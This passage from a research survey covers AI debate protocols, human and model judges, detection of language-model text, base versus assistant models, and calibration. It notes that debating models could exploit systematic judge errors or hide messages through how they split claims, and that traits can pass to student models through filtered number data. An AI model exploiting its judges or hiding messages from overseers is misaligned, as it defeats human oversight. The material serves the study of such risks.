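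Li and colleagues also prove that a checker can't do much better if it can only ask for human judgements and can't analyse how people arrive at them. When every step of an argument has a sensitivity of at least $\rho$ and all the bottom claims are different, a checker that errs at most 1% of the time needs at least $0.98\,\rho^d$ judgements, which is 63 in the example.

### The person who judges the last claim

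Both debate protocols treat the human judgement of the last claim as correct by definition. If judges made even a few errors, a single loss would no longer show that a prover is dishonest. Suppose a judge gets 2% of the final claims wrong, at random. An honest prover would then almost certainly lose at least once in 290 debates. The overseer would have to compare loss rates instead, which in the example are 2% for an honest prover and at least 3.5% for a dishonest one. Telling these rates apart with 99% confidence takes about 2,500 debates.

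Errors that follow a pattern are worse. If people reliably misjudge a certain kind of claim, a prover can learn to base its false arguments on such claims, and more debates won't expose the errors. Using a model as the judge doesn't remove the problem. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), which uses weaker models to judge stronger ones, cites research showing that model judges can match human preferences more than 80% of the time. But the same research found that these judges are influenced by the order and length of the answers and tend to favour their own.

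Debate also only checks whether claims are true. A prover can often choose among many equally good ways to split a claim, and could use this choice to hide a message, as a keyed watermark does by choosing among synonyms. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list both hidden information and systematic human error as open problems.

An experiment could test the assumption about the judge directly. Researchers would need questions whose answers they know and the judges don't, such as whether a program contains a bug that the researchers planted. They would train some provers to defend true answers and others to defend false ones, then collect the small claims that the debates end on. They would mix these with claims drawn at random from the same arguments, and judges would assess them all without knowing which were which. If the judges are wrong on 2% of the random claims but 6% of the ones that debates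 end on, about 370 claims of each kind would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

The researchers could then repeat this with stronger provers and the same judges. If the error rate on the final claims rises with the provers' computing power, the provers are learning to exploit the judges' mistakes, and the theorems' assumption fails when overseers most need it to hold.

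## Whether trained language models can be told from the people they imitate

The theorems so far assume an imitator that passes some class of tests. Whether real language models pass depends heavily on who tests them. Converting accuracy to advantage makes the experiments easier to compare. A judge who sees human and machine texts equally often and labels a fraction $a$ of them correctly has an advantage of $2a-1$.

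### Ordinary people in conversation

In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) ran Turing's imitation game with recent models. Each interrogator chatted with a person and a machine at the same time. In two initial studies, 126 undergraduates and 158 paid online participants played 1,023 games of up to five minutes. In a later study, 205 online participants played 396 games of fifteen minutes.

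Some models got little more than an instruction to convince the interrogator that they were human. Others also got a persona, that of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, was included to check that interrogators could spot a weak imitator. The table shows how often interrogators picked the machine as the human.

| Machine | 5 minutes | 15 minutes |
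|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | |
| GPT-5 with persona | | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 405B with persona | 56% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B without persona | 38% | |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | |
| ELIZA | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% | |

By the usual criterion, the three models with a persona passed, since interrogators could not pick out the human more than half the time. But if GPT-4.5 had been indistinguishable from a person, interrogators would have judged it to be the human about 50% of the time, and they did so 73% of the time. Someone who reversed every verdict on GPT-4.5 would therefore be right 73% of the time, an advantage of 0.46. In *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026) object that the judges in such tests told the two apart quite well but mislabeled them. They suspect that a machine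 can win by always giving replies that judges find most human. Real people vary more, so a judge who compared many conversations could notice the sameness.

Jones and Bergen concede that a model judged human well over 50% of the time also differs from people. They reply that people differ from one another too, and that some would beat most others at seeming human. This is a fair defence of GPT-4.5 as a copy of one convincing person, but not of the population it played against. Llama is closer to the standard. It won 84 of 151 long games, an advantage of about 0.11, which chance could explain.

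These tests were also fairly weak. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of the five-minute games. The most accurate interrogators typed nonsense or tried to override the model's instructions, but few people tried either. Results from other settings are mixed. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports that a model passed in Finnish, but that some other versions of the test had different results. In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), 17 people and 19 models judged one another in group chats, and the models passed for human only some of the time.

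### Practised readers

Some people are much better at telling model text from human text. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, paid readers to judge 300 English non-fiction articles. Half came from American newspapers and magazines, and GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet or o1-pro wrote the other half from the same headlines.

Four readers who never used language models for writing caught 56.7% of the AI articles in the first batch and wrongly flagged 51.7% of the human ones, an advantage of 0.05. They still rated their certainty at 4 out of 5. Five readers who regularly wrote or edited with such models caught 92.7% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged 4% of the human ones. The majority vote of these five was wrong on one of the 300 articles.

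For the hardest batch, the researchers had o1-pro rewrite its articles to sound more human. The majority vote of the five experts still caught all 30, while the commercial detector GPTZero caught 47% and the open-source Binoculars 7%. One expert caught none because they relied too much on informality as a sign of a human author. The researchers had recruited four of the five because their backgrounds resembled that of an early top scorer, so the result shows that readers with this skill exist but not how common they are.

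Jones and Bergen found no link between accuracy and how often people used chatbots. This is compatible with Russell and colleagues' finding, because their experts worked with AI prose for a living or nearly so, and could reread a finished article of several hundred words. Most of those articles also came from models that had not been told to evade detection. An overseer could afford this kind of test, but it isn't cheap. At $2 per reader, a vote of five costs $10 per article.

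### Trained classifiers

A classifier trained on a particular model's output is an even stronger test, because it can learn the patterns in that model's writing from thousands of examples. In *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language* (2025), Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues had nine open models write one-sentence replies to posts on X, Bluesky and Reddit in the style of particular users, then trained a classifier to tell these from real replies.

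When the models had only a description of the user, the classifier was right at least 85% of the time for every model on every platform. Giving the models examples of the user's replies and relevant earlier posts made them harder to detect. So did generating 20 replies and keeping the one a second classifier rated most human. Accuracy still mostly stayed between 70% and 80%, an advantage of 0.4 to 0.6 on a single sentence. An overseer who sees a whole account does better. If a classifier is right 75% of the time and its errors are independent, a majority vote over 21 replies is right more than 99% of the time.

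In this study, further training on human posts had mixed effects and made some models easier to detect. *When Detection Fails* (2025) found a clearer benefit with tweets. After such training, the share of tweets that people identified correctly fell from 61.2% to 53.9%. The most successful model, a version of GPT-4o trained on more data, reduced a trained classifier's accuracy by nearly 30 points.

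*Beyond pass or fail* (Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues, 2026) compared people, models and a classifier on the same material. People and models answered questions about short stories that depend on deception, irony or misunderstanding. Judges then saw one human and one AI answer to the same story and had to say which was which. The study had 3,824 human participants. The paper notes that judges can fail either because the texts contain no usable difference or because the judges miss a difference that is there. In the terms of the earlier sections, the statistical distance is small in the first case, and the tests are too weak in the second.

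Human judges were too weak a test of GPT-5's answers. Accuracy was measured by d′, where 0 is guessing. People scored 0.77 when asked to find the AI answer and only 0.27 when asked to find the human one. For an unbiased judge, 0.27 means being right at most 58% of the time. GPT-5 scored about 2 as a judge on both tasks, which means being right at least 84% of the time. A simple classifier that used only features such as length, typos, punctuation and repetition was right 92.5% of the time.

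That last figure, 92.5% accuracy on pairs, corresponds to an advantage of 0.85. Seeing two answers side by side can at most double the advantage available from one, so the statistical distance between human and GPT-5 answers to these stories was at least about 0.4.

A model that stands out because of its typos and punctuation may be safe, since these are harmless. But the event lemma requires a small ε for every test in the class, and any class that contains this classifier has an ε of at least 0.4 here. Using the lemma for such a model therefore requires leaving style out of the tests and checking for specific harms instead.

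GPT-5's success as a judge may not carry over to other ways of asking. *Represented but misread* (2026) reports that language models are weak judges when shown a single text and asked whether a person or an AI wrote it. Each model's errors lean toward one of the two answers, but which answer varies by model. The training that turns a model into a helpful assistant makes it a worse judge.

### Before and after assistant training

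Most of the models in these experiments had been further trained to be helpful assistants, which deliberately moves their writing away from ordinary human writing. Researchers call a model before this training a base model. If a detector identifies an assistant's text, the cause may be this later training rather than a failure to imitate.

In *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026) compared base models with their assistant versions by giving both the same human-written openings to continue. The openings came from abstracts, stories, opinion pieces, essays and news, and all continuations were about as long as the human originals. Kang and colleagues made a similar comparison for conversation. In one of their tasks, the model plays a traveller with a private list of wishes, talking to a travel assistant.

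| Measure | Base models | Assistant versions |
|---|---|---|
| Texts that the detector Pangram flags as AI | 9.2% | 98.5% |
| Texts that GPTZero flags as AI | 2.9% | 84.5% |
| Wishes per message from the traveller (real people: 0.9) | 0.9–1.2 | 2.8–6.6 |

When asked how they are, people and base models reply that they are fine, while the assistant version also replies that it would like outdoor seating.

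In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) followed two small model families through training and found that the models' stories became more predictable at each stage. When scored by a model from the other family, stories from the trained versions were 7% to 25% less surprising per token than those from the base versions.

The same shift appears when models predict people's decisions. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) tested how well models predicted each response in records of 208,021 people in psychology experiments. They used log loss, so any difference between two models' scores is a difference in KL divergence from human behaviour. Assistant versions did worse than their base models in almost every comparison. The average effect was small, about 0.1 standard deviations, but it grew from 0.02 in the Qwen2 models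 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, while the base models kept improving.

Later training need not have this effect. Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur, a model trained further on some of these experiments. It predicted people better than its base model did, even on tasks it was not trained on, by 0.28 standard deviations.

Kang and colleagues' base models scored 0.95 to 0.97 out of 1 on MAUVE, which sorts texts into clusters by meaning and compares how often human and model texts fall in each. But MAUVE is a coarse test, and a low flag rate from Pangram may only mean that Pangram responds to the assistant style. Other tests do distinguish base-model text from human text. The detector in *Diversity Boosts AI-Generated Text Detection* (2025), which tracks how much the predictability of a text varies, was right 97.3% of the time on base-model text, against 100% for some later versions. Anand and colleagues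 found that human continuations shared longer word sequences with a large collection of older web text than base-model continuations did, in all five types of writing. In Pagan and colleagues' study, base models were the hardest to detect but still far from undetectable.

Some of the remaining difference may come from how people run the models. Pagan and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.8, a common setting that favours likelier words, so the replies were less varied than the model's own probabilities would produce. The evidence comes almost entirely from open models, many of them small, so it doesn't show how well the base versions of the strongest commercial models would imitate people.

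### Imitating a particular person

A judge who knows the demonstrator has information that a stranger lacks. *Individual Turing Test* (Guo, 2026) used more than ten years of one volunteer's private messages to build imitations by several methods. Judges chose which of several possible replies most plausibly came from the volunteer. None of the methods fooled judges who knew the volunteer, but they did much better with strangers.

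In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) turned the task into a live chat. Their system imitated one of the researchers, also from ten years of messages, and 20 of that person's friends and colleagues acted as interrogators. The players discussed a set topic, such as how to rescue a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper, so that interrogators couldn't identify the researcher by asking about personal facts, such as last year's birthday present. Interrogators chose the system over a friend pretending to be the researcher in 7 of 10 rounds, and chose the real researcher over the system in 13 of 20.

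Neither result differs reliably from chance, but this is mostly because the study is small. Thirteen out of 20 is compatible with a true recognition rate from about 43% to 82%. At the top of that range, the interrogators' advantage would be 0.64.

Larger studies of decisions and opinions suggest that models capture people in general better than they capture individuals. Wellyanto and colleagues cite 19 preregistered studies of "digital twins", models that were each given one person's answers to more than 500 survey questions. The correlation between the twins' responses and those of the people they imitated was only 0.20. Binz and colleagues found that giving a model a participant's age, nationality, education and similar details barely changed how well it predicted that participant.

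### Models that imitate other models

A demonstrator can also be another model. After ChatGPT appeared, several groups trained small open models on its answers. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), by Gudibande and colleagues, found that human raters judged the output of such models to be close to ChatGPT's, while targeted tests showed a large gap. The models had learned ChatGPT's style, which raters notice at once, but not its knowledge.

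The 2024 survey *Securing Large Language Models* still listed factuality, coding and problem solving as areas where copies fell short. Developers have continued to train small models on the output of larger ones, and one of the nine models in Pagan and colleagues' study was made this way. The 2023 figures are weak evidence about today's copies, but relying on raters is still risky. The main result of the 2026 experiment described earlier, in which a small model learned from GPT-5.1's answers, was again how often judges preferred the small model's replies. This preference rate does not measure how much of GPT-5.1's knowledge the small model acquired.

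#### A trait that passes through numbers

Copies can also acquire traits that nobody intended to pass on. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes an effect that Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025. A teacher model is instructed, for example, to be obsessed with cats, and then continues sequences of numbers like "845, 778, 982". A student model trained only on those numbers sometimes names the cat as its favourite animal and answers with "Purrfect!" The effect appeared reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also in two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-4B.

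This data would all pass a filter that removes every mention of cats. Yet it can't be computationally indistinguishable from an ordinary teacher's numbers, because training a student is an efficient way to tell them apart. The test is to train a student on the numbers, ask for its favourite animal, and output 1 if the answer is a cat. If an undetectable watermark were the only difference between two sets of training data, no one without the key could use this test to distinguish them.

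The hybrid argument shows why a filter may still find nothing. Suppose training on 10,000 sequences from the cat-loving teacher raises the probability of "cat" by 0.5. A single sequence then need only give some test an average advantage of 0.5/10,000, or 0.00005. A filter that judges one sequence at a time could have almost no basis for rejecting any of them, while a student that learns from all 10,000 combines their effects. Developers who train on another model's output therefore need to test the student as well as screen the data.

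It is unclear how widely the effect occurs. The 2026 paper attributes it to LoRA, a form of training that uses fewer computing resources because it adjusts a small set of added parameters instead of the whole network. The paper studies open models because OpenAI does not disclose how its own service trains models. If the explanation holds in general, ordinary full training would be much less prone to the effect.

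### Calibration in trained networks

Another way to check an imitator is to test it for multicalibration, which compares the model's probabilities with what people do. The boosting construction achieves multicalibration by design, but nobody trains language models that way. *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (2023), by Błasiok and colleagues, gives a reason ordinary training might produce it anyway.

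Let $f(x)$ be a network's probability that the answer $y$ is 1. Let $c$ be a smaller network that looks for errors and outputs values between −1 and 1, and write

$$\beta=\mathbb{E}\bigl[c(x,f(x))\,(y-f(x))\bigr].$$

Replacing $f$ with $f+\beta c$ and clipping the result lowers the average squared error by at least $\beta^2$, as in a round of boosting. The corrected predictor is also a neural network, only slightly larger than $f$.

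Now suppose that the best network of that larger size has an error at most α below the best of the original size, and that training came within η of the best for its own size. The correction cannot gain more than $\alpha+\eta$, so

$$|\beta|\le\sqrt{\alpha+\eta}.$$

With α at 0.0001 and perfect training, no small network can detect a miscalibration above 0.01. As the size grows in such steps, the error can drop by more than 0.0001 at most 2,500 times, by the counting argument used for boosting, so most sizes are not followed by such a drop. This result depends on near-perfect training, as does Cao and Vempala's theorem for text. If training ends with an error 0.01 above the best possible, the bound on β rises from 0.01 to about 0.1.

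Kang and colleagues measured each language model's log loss on human messages and on messages the model had written itself. In Hu and Vadhan's result, an imitator that passes its tests is a nearly optimal predictor if these two losses are also equal. They were nearly equal for the base models, but the assistant versions had very low loss on their own messages and markedly higher loss on human ones, much like the overconfident hospital program.

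These were single turns in a conversation. Over longer texts, the growing randomness that Cao, Valiant and Liang measured makes the two losses diverge. Equality on average is also weaker than multicalibration, since a model could be overconfident about teenagers' messages and underconfident about lawyers' and still have equal losses on average. Researchers could check for this by computing both losses separately for each group of writers.
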